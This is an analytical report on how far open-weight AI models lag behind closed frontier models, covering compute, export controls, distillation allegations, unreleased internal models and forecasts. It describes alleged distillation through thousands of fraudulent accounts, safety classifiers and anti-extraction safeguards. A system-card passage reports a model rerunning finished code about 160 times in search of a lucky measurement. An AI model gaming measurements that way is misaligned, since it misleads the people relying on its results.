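Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute can matter this much even when training runs are modest, because companies use most of it for experiments, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains. Even the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

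Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the effect of experiments on research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The exponents are assumed rather than measured. Under them, a company with equally good researchers and a tenth of the compute would make progress 10^−0.45 ≈ 0.35 times as fast, and would fall further behind every year if it worked alone.

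The measured lag has not grown that way. Each new improvement may take more experiments to find, so the leaders' extra compute improves their models less than the formula implies. Followers may also learn from the leaders when researchers change jobs or reconstruct a method from public hints. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

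Even a follower that understood a new method at once would have to train a model with it, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example. Another month or two to work out the method would bring the total close to the lag of four to six months on ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days seems too short for this sequence, but the model was a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot had already done much of the work when the closed model it matched came out.

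Rediscovery also explains why the lag changes so much from one release to the next, whereas a shortage of chips would produce a steadier lag. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a frontier developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. DeepSeek-R1 appeared when others were closing the gap in reasoning, and it was only weeks behind the full version of o1 on ECI.

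Closed developers also learn from open ones. DeepSeek has published papers on methods it developed, including a reinforcement learning algorithm, and closed developers can read them. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. Closed developers can therefore use open developers' work directly, while open developers have to guess at much of what closed ones do. The richest companies also attract researchers with higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

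### Chips and export controls

The United States bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are based. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire, a fellow there, credits these controls with helping to produce an American lead of about seven months. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. Chinese chips have not made up for the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

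American officials allege that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's report on V4 doesn't name the chips it used, although its report on V3 did. If the allegation is true, the export controls have limited Chinese developers less than the rules suggest. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, expects that closing the loopholes would extend the American lead to years.

Export controls can't explain why American open-weight models also lag. Amazon is free to buy the best chips, but its Ergo model was nearly six months behind the frontier by Raschka's count. Meta had plenty of chips in 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B was only one to two months behind. Both cases suggest that the lag depends on a company's total computing power and on how much of it the company uses for a model it will give away.

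### Customers and practice tasks

Closed developers can study how customers use their models. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, argues that American models improve through a feedback loop as users around the world do serious work with them, while chip shortages slow Chinese developers' attempts to improve theirs.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on the website of a US congressional commission, describes a loop that favours open models, in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption. By March 2026, people outside Alibaba had built more than 100,000 variants of its Qwen models.

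Heavy use of an open-weight model doesn't always give its developer much information. When Airbnb runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba doesn't see the conversations. Modified versions that others publish show which changes work, but not where a model failed a customer. Outsiders can't tell how much a closed developer gains from records of conversations, so the lack of them is a plausible but poorly supported cause of the lag.

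The need for reinforcement learning environments probably delays open-weight developers more than it stops them, since they can buy older environments at a discount. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that finding good training prompts, especially ones with carefully designed environments, is now often the hardest part of preparing data.

### Which weights companies publish

A company at the frontier can widen the gap by keeping its best model closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on ECI, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scores 150.0. So OpenAI had the knowledge and the chips to release a stronger open-weight model.

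Meta's change of policy had a larger effect. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. It scores 155.1 on ECI, and the first closed models to score higher came out two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the best open-weight model would have been about two months behind, instead of five months, which was Kimi K2.6's lag later that April. The two-month estimate is uncertain because the interval for Muse Spark's score runs from 151.5 to 163.7.

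Companies sometimes change how openly they release their models. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's example. Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. The measured lag therefore depends partly on business strategy, which can change faster than chip supplies or research skill.

### Allegations of distillation from closed models

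The most detailed allegations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
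| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning |

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also alleges that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic can count the traffic on its own service, but outsiders can't check how it identified the companies. Anthropic competes with all three, and it used the allegations to argue for export controls, which it already supported. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical public reaction. Critics pointed to Anthropic's own data collection, including its downloading of books, over which it paid authors $1.5 billion in a settlement.

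The allegations also differ greatly in scale. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have obtained about 1.2 billion. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model takes around 4 billion tokens. MiniMax's alleged total could therefore support a large training effort, while DeepSeek's looks more like an experiment or a supplement.

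In September, the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list. The agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens from American models, that distillation is the "critical core" of their model development, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

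Some of the advisory's details don't fit the release dates. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out after R1's release in January 2025, so their outputs could only have been used to train later versions. GPT-5 didn't come out until August. The agencies serve a government that is trying to preserve America's lead, so their judgement about the "core" of Chinese development needs more support than the fact that distillation took place.

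Chinese records confirm that developers use the output of US models to train their own. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models. These examples show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to the strongest Chinese models.

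In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments, according to an American official. That official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese developers and American officials each have an interest in crediting their own side's work.

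### How much distillation shortens the lag

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs to reach broad frontier abilities by several times, but less than tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it may explain only some of the reduction in tokens.

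A k-fold saving in compute is equivalent to 12 × ln k / ln g months of progress at the frontier, where g is the factor by which effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows each year. A threefold saving is equivalent to about seven months if only efficiency improves, at sixfold a year, and about four months if developers also quadruple their training compute each year. On these assumptions, the lag without distillation would be roughly twice the four to six months measured on ECI.

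Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is smaller and falling. Distilled examples, typically from around a million prompts, only get a model started on a new skill, and their share of its final performance has shrunk as reinforcement learning has grown. Lambert also thinks the strongest closed models are too expensive to use as graders throughout reinforcement learning, and that Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on K3 or GLM-5.2. Open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

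Lambert was responding to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation takes place during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and that distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. If good tasks are now the scarcest input to training, as Lambert says, a closed model that writes them could matter more than the number of copied answers suggests. MiniMax's alleged switch to the newest Claude within a day also suggests that it valued having a stronger model to distill from. Lambert replies that Anthropic described very few samples for reinforcement learning.

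Lambert's argument is stronger for the final performance of models with a mature training process, while the opposing argument is stronger when a developer enters a new field, where a few good examples can save months of failed attempts. Neither side has measured the effect on a current frontier-scale model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building software exploits. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so data copied from Claude would contain few examples of that skill.

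Other evidence makes this explanation less convincing. K3 also did poorly on FrontierMath, and safety filters don't block mathematics. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits only weeks later, so filters on closed models did not keep that skill from open-weight developers for long. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, which would produce the same pattern without any copying.

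A controlled experiment could measure distillation's share directly. Researchers would start with several copies of one base model, pre-trained on text with as little AI writing as possible. One copy would learn from examples made without an outside teacher, another from an open-weight model's outputs, and a third from a closed model's outputs, with its developer's permission. Researchers would then give all the copies the same amount of reinforcement learning, and test them on private questions and long tasks at several points during training.

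At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a final difference of 3.5 points would equal three months of progress. If Lambert is right, the differences would shrink as reinforcement learning continued, and the open-weight teacher would do about as well as the closed one. A university could afford to run this experiment with a small model, but the result might not hold for a model with trillions of parameters. The companies that could run it at that size have commercial reasons to keep the result private.

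## Developers' disclosures about unreleased models

Companies keep some models private, and published estimates of the lag behind closed models exclude them. Epoch AI, Raschka and yaroslavvb all measure the lag from the day a closed model became publicly available. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI's May 2026 table includes an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but without an ECI score.

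If an open-weight model matches a closed model released L months earlier, and the closed model's developer had been using it for D months before its release, the open-weight model is L + D months behind the first appearance of that ability. Release dates give L, but developers seldom publish when their staff first used a model, so the evidence on D comes from a few cases.

### The announced o3 and the released o3

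OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released a different model under the same name on 16 April 2025, so the 117 days between those dates are not a direct measurement of D.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model solved 75.7% of 100 semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The second run used 172 times as much computation as the first. At OpenAI's later prices for o3-pro, the two runs would have cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while paying a person to solve one would cost about $5.

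The released o3 scored much lower than the preview on the same puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it got 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that customers would get less test-time compute than the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, but did not train the released model on them directly.

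OpenAI had announced that o3 solved more than 25% of FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI measured a lower score in April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. *Nobody's Perfect*, an article on the news site Techstrong.ai, quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute, or an older set of 180 problems instead of the newer set of 290.

The 117 days could therefore underestimate or overestimate D. In April, customers still couldn't buy a model that matched the December puzzle score, so the wait for that result was longer. But part of the December result came from computation that few customers would have paid for, and from training on similar puzzles. OpenAI also hasn't said how long its staff had the preview before announcing it.

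The release announcement for o3 describes some of the work that goes into turning a preview into a product. OpenAI (2025) says it rebuilt its safety training data, adding refusals for biological threats and malware, and trained a monitor that flagged about 99% of the biological-risk conversations in a test by its own red team. It also says it trained o3 to use tools, and reports that o3 did better than o1 in competition mathematics at the same cost. The announcement doesn't date this work, so some of it may have been done before the December preview.

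### Claude Mythos Preview

The dates are much clearer for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that an early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had already spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, the company's first such review before internal use. The public learned of the model through a data leak in March, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

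Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners that would use the model for defensive security work, and mentions over 40 further organisations. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

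One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes the two as the same model, except that Fable 5 has safety classifiers. When a request touches a high-risk area such as cybersecurity or biology, the classifiers block Fable 5's response and the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, attributed the timing largely to greater confidence in these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

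The price also fell, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for partners using Mythos Preview to $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Price isn't the same as running cost, but the drop is consistent with developers spending part of the interval making a model cheaper to serve.

General customers got a model of this class 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. The February version was an early one, and Anthropic may have reached the model's final level only shortly before announcing it on 7 April, so D was between 63 and 105 days. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score on the Progress Index 175 days, or just under six months, after Fable 5's release. Adding D puts Ergo eight to nine months behind Anthropic's first use of a model that capable.

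This sum doesn't work for abilities that the developer never releases to everyone. Fable 5's classifiers block the most advanced cyber work, so D has no end date for that work. In mid-August, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, before ordinary customers could get that ability from Anthropic. Only the total can be measured in such a case, and here it was about five and a half months, counted from 24 February.

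### Government limits on release

In June 2026 the US government also began to affect release dates. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales.

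On 26 June the Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June and that Fable 5 was due back the next day.

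These interruptions make even L less certain. Raschka counts from Fable 5's first release on 9 June, which gives Ergo a lag of 175 days. Counting from Fable 5's return on 1 July would cut the lag to 153 days.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the Commerce Department's letter as the start of a system of government control over frontier releases. The formal rules are looser, because an executive order provides only for a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" with heightened cybersecurity risks. In July the government had not yet published the framework's definitions or procedures, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

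### Models that outsiders know only by report

A developer can hold a nearly finished model that it doesn't consider fit to sell. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Without test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, this case doesn't show how far ahead of the public models OpenAI was.

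Other internal models become known through their results. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as the technology site GeekRadar reported. The papers show that the model existed by that date. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a single attempt at a customer's question. Proof-checking software can pick out one correct proof from thousands of attempts, so a developer that pays for that many attempts can get results that an ordinary service could not offer.

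| Model | Earliest known internal date | Announcement | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not disclosed | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025, as a different model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None; Fable 5, of the same class, on 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not disclosed | None; press report on 28 September 2026 | None |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Not disclosed | Papers dated 4 December 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 |

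### Estimates of the usual delay

Outside estimates of D range from weeks to most of a year, partly because they measure from different starting points. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. They count ten months for o1, from the first reports of the method behind it in November 2023 to its release in September 2024. Neither starting point marks a usable product, because a model fresh from pre-training still needs post-training, and an early version of a method may be far weaker than the model eventually released.

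Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much the starting point matters. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model had been trained nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released the first version seven months before his statement and an improved one three months before it. The delay between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the first version, or six to nine months if he meant the improved one.

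Buck and Anders guess that working at a frontier company is currently worth about as much as seeing public information from 2.5 months in the future. Company staff they asked gave a similar median answer. The figure also covers safety methods, training techniques and rumours, so it isn't a direct estimate of D. However, Buck and Anders add that companies now tend to release models fairly quickly after finishing training and tests. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that developers use models internally for weeks or months before release.

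Developers have commercial reasons to keep the delay short. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. A developer well ahead of its rivals would face less of this pressure.

A typical D of two to four months fits the recent cases best. Added to the public lag of four to six months on ECI, it would put open-weight models roughly six to ten months behind what closed developers have in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the Progress Index at release, so its total lag would be four to six months if Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched, took as long to release as Mythos-class models did in the spring. A minor upgrade to a model already on sale may have needed much less time.

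### What a delay in months leaves out

A company with a short release delay can still hold a much stronger model than it sells. On its own version of ECI, which includes private benchmarks, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, equivalent to about five months of extra progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to everyone nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the trend. The estimate for Mythos Preview has wide error bars because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely.

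A developer's staff can use an unreleased model for research before outsiders get access. Anthropic says it used Mythos Preview extensively in daily work but that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. The system card also describes a weakness that a benchmark score would not reveal. In one session, the model ran about 160 more experiments on code it had finished optimizing, mostly repeating identical code in search of a lucky measurement.

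AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that developers have a growing incentive to keep models that can do research to themselves rather than sell competitors the same advantage. Anthropic's survey suggests that this incentive was still limited in April 2026, though a small survey of a company's own staff isn't conclusive.

Selective disclosure can make developers' internal lead look larger or smaller than it is, because they publicize their best results but stay silent about most unreleased models. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release, so the lack of earlier cards for unreleased models doesn't show that Anthropic had no stronger models in reserve.

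### Rules on disclosing internal use

Some laws now cover models before release. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. Under SB 53, companies send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to Buck and Anders. A company could therefore use a model internally for weeks before even the regulator receives a report on it. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers file a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

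It's hard to define what should trigger such a report. Some rules exempt research, and it's often unclear whether staff are studying a model or using it for ordinary work. Internal models may also change continuously, without the numbered versions that customers see. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The most capable model in its February 2026 report was Opus 4.6, although staff began using Mythos Preview that month.

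Outsiders also have trouble checking the reports. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, but most readers don't have the opportunity to question the company.

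Even a complete risk report may not reveal D. Outsiders would also need to know when staff first used the model and how it scored on a public test at that point, when run at a cost customers could afford. Anthropic has published the date of first use for Mythos Preview, but most of the scores in the system card come from the final version.

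## Forecasts of whether the gap will close

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), published in June 2026, fits a straight line to the lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. That lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reaches zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, offered the date half-jokingly. The post repeats the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis' benchmarks, but the average lag across them was flat at just under five months.

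On 3 December Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on the related Progress Index. The straight line, which had forecast a lag of zero, was therefore wrong by about three months, and the flat average by just under two. The line was probably somewhat more accurate on its own index, where only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of K3.1 Pro when K3.1 Pro launched in October. But a lag of zero means that no closed model is ahead, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 31 points on the Progress Index.

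The line failed mainly because most of the catching up had happened in coding, where the lag had already fallen from 15 months to one or two and could not fall much further. On most of the other tests, the lag had risen. If the coding lag fell by about 13 months and the average lag across all 18 tests stayed level, the lag on the other 17 must have risen by about 0.8 months on average. This did not show in the Intelligence Index because agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, by scaling01's count.

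The date also depended heavily on the latest release. In yaroslavvb's figures for the same index, the lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. If GLM-5.2, which lagged by 3.4 months in June 2026, is the second point instead, the line reaches zero in March 2027.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

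In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends on two indexes and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but would never catch up on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

scaling01 also forecast when Chinese models would reach 161 on ECI, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview. The central date was 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Moonshot's own trend line gave an earlier date, 23 December.

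These dates now look too late. scaling01 put Mythos Preview about level with Claude Fable 5, and K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Fable 5 on the Progress Index when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The Progress Index has tended to show shorter lags than ECI, so K3.1 Pro's ECI score will be the proper test.

scaling01 had also argued that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both were out by October, yet K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on one index and overtook GPT-6 Astra on the other.

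Most published forecasts of the gap come from individuals rather than prediction markets or expert surveys. The closest thing to a poll is scaling01's report that a circle of followers expected Kimi K3 to score 158–159 on ECI. It scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's September table. The forecast was therefore 0.7–1.7 points too high, which is a small error for a score but equals three to seven weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

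### Catching up in half the time

The best-known argument that the gap is closing comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Cloutier and colleagues divide language models into three generations and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model in each. They conclude that this time has halved with each generation. The first figure in the table is measured from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

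| Generation | First closed model | Matched by | Time taken | Average interval between closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

Each generation has its own benchmarks. The first set includes school mathematics and short programming problems, and the third includes long software projects and web research. Cloutier and colleagues set the generation's best result to 100, express every other model's result relative to it, and average the benchmarks with equal weight.

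This method gives hard tests more influence. If the best model scores 80% on one test and 20% on another, a raw percentage point counts as 1.25 points on the first and 5 on the second. The method also makes gaps in different generations hard to compare. Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and R1 started 12.1 points behind o1, but the two figures are on different scales.

The halving also depends on a close judgment about when open-weight models matched o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues date this to R1's May 2025 update, but on both ECI and Raschka's index, the original R1 had already matched it in January, 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. Using the January date, the three catch-up times are 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, and all of the improvement comes before 2025. The last figure rises to six months if the third generation starts with the higher-scoring GPT-5.2.

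Closed developers also release models much more often than they used to. Dividing the catch-up time by the average interval between releases gives 2.4 intervals in the first generation, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Open-weight models are catching up sooner in calendar time, but they are still two or three releases behind. If the catch-up time kept halving, it would be about 2.4 months for the next generation and 1.2 for the one after that, so the lag would keep shrinking without reaching zero.

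There are still good reasons to expect fast catching up, because methods spread through publications and people. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes Chinese developers building openly on one another's work, while engineers in Silicon Valley trade technical secrets with friends after hours. Lambert thinks the Chinese approach spreads breakthroughs faster, and that a discovery that put open models ahead would most likely come from China.

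Falling training costs let more organisations build a model near the frontier, but they also help the leaders, who can spend the savings on a larger model. Lambert thinks open models could win if training became at least 100 times cheaper. That would take about two and a half years at the sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated. The closed developers would have the same methods by then.

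### Why the gap might widen

Larger compute budgets have not widened the gap so far, though they are the most obvious reason to expect it to widen. In Interconnects, Lambert calls it surprising that closed models' lead did not grow from the second half of 2025 onward. A possible explanation is that ability rises with the logarithm of compute. If so, a company with ten times its rival's compute stays ahead by a fixed amount, and its lead grows only if that ratio grows.

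AI systems that speed up research could widen the gap. Chris McGuire suggested in the CFR article on DeepSeek V4 that this may already be happening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. This would favour whichever developer has the best internal model, but the advantage is limited because followers can use public models for their own research, and these are usually only a few months older.

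Lambert expects feedback from users to matter more, because developers may be able to train directly on what happens when people use Claude Code or Codex at work. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate.

Closed developers are also making their models harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October. One stops users from extracting the model's reasoning by editing a conversation's history, and another strengthens the separation between older and newer models. If developers restricted their best models to approved customers, distillers would have no access to those models' answers. Lambert doubts that any change in distillation will decide the outcome. But if distillation saves as much compute as Epoch AI guesses, fully effective defences would roughly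 double the lag, and the change should be visible within a release or two.

The best evidence that the gap is already widening comes from private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. The results Amazon published with its Ergo model on 1 December show how much the measured gap still depends on the choice of test.

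| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| FMR-Bench (Amazon's held-out tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |

Both open-weight models, Ergo and K3.1 Pro, score higher than both closed models on DeepSWE. On FMR-Bench, which Amazon built from its own work in areas from retail to chip design, Ergo beats K3.1 Pro but trails both closed models by at least 15 points. Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro there is weak evidence that it is more capable, because Amazon chose the tasks and may have trained Ergo for similar work. Amazon had no reason to make the closed models look good, so their lead is stronger evidence.

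### A steady lag, if someone pays for it

Lambert wrote in February that by far the most likely outcome was for open models to stay six to nine months behind. Every few months a new open-weight model sets off talk of convergence, and then the closed developers release something better. In its report on V4, DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR. Epoch AI's averages of 3.5 and four months also suggest a roughly steady lag, though shorter than Lambert's range.

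By the middle of the year, Lambert expected American closed developers to eventually pull clearly ahead for financial reasons, calling the long-term path "more of an economics question" than one of ability. In Lambert's view, Chinese developers have the talent and enough computing power to keep up on established benchmarks, but each new generation of models costs more, and developers need revenue to attract the funding for it. Lambert predicted that some Chinese developers would have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, and that the effect would show in their models three to nine months later.

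Licences already reflect the need for revenue. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed several licences that restrict large commercial users. Those for Meta's Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 set the same $20 million threshold for hosting companies. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but its licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing when another company hosts the model, so some developers restrict commercial use without closing their models.

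### Who will keep publishing weights

The supply of strong open-weight models depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese. If the Chinese companies had all stopped releasing them before K3.1 Pro, Ergo might well have been the best open-weight model on 3 December, and the lag on Raschka's index would have been 177 days instead of 93. American releases like Ergo therefore limit how far the gap could widen if Chinese developers did stop. Lambert expects American open models to start regaining ground in adoption in early 2027.

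China's government may influence that choice. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through APIs, websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, gives the technical thresholds. A large model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

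- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3 passes the second threshold and DeepSeek V4 Pro passes the third, but both are exempt because their weights are already public. The exemption may not cover the release of the next model of that class, because its weights will not be public until then. Almost any open-weight model strong enough to narrow the gap would meet the third condition.

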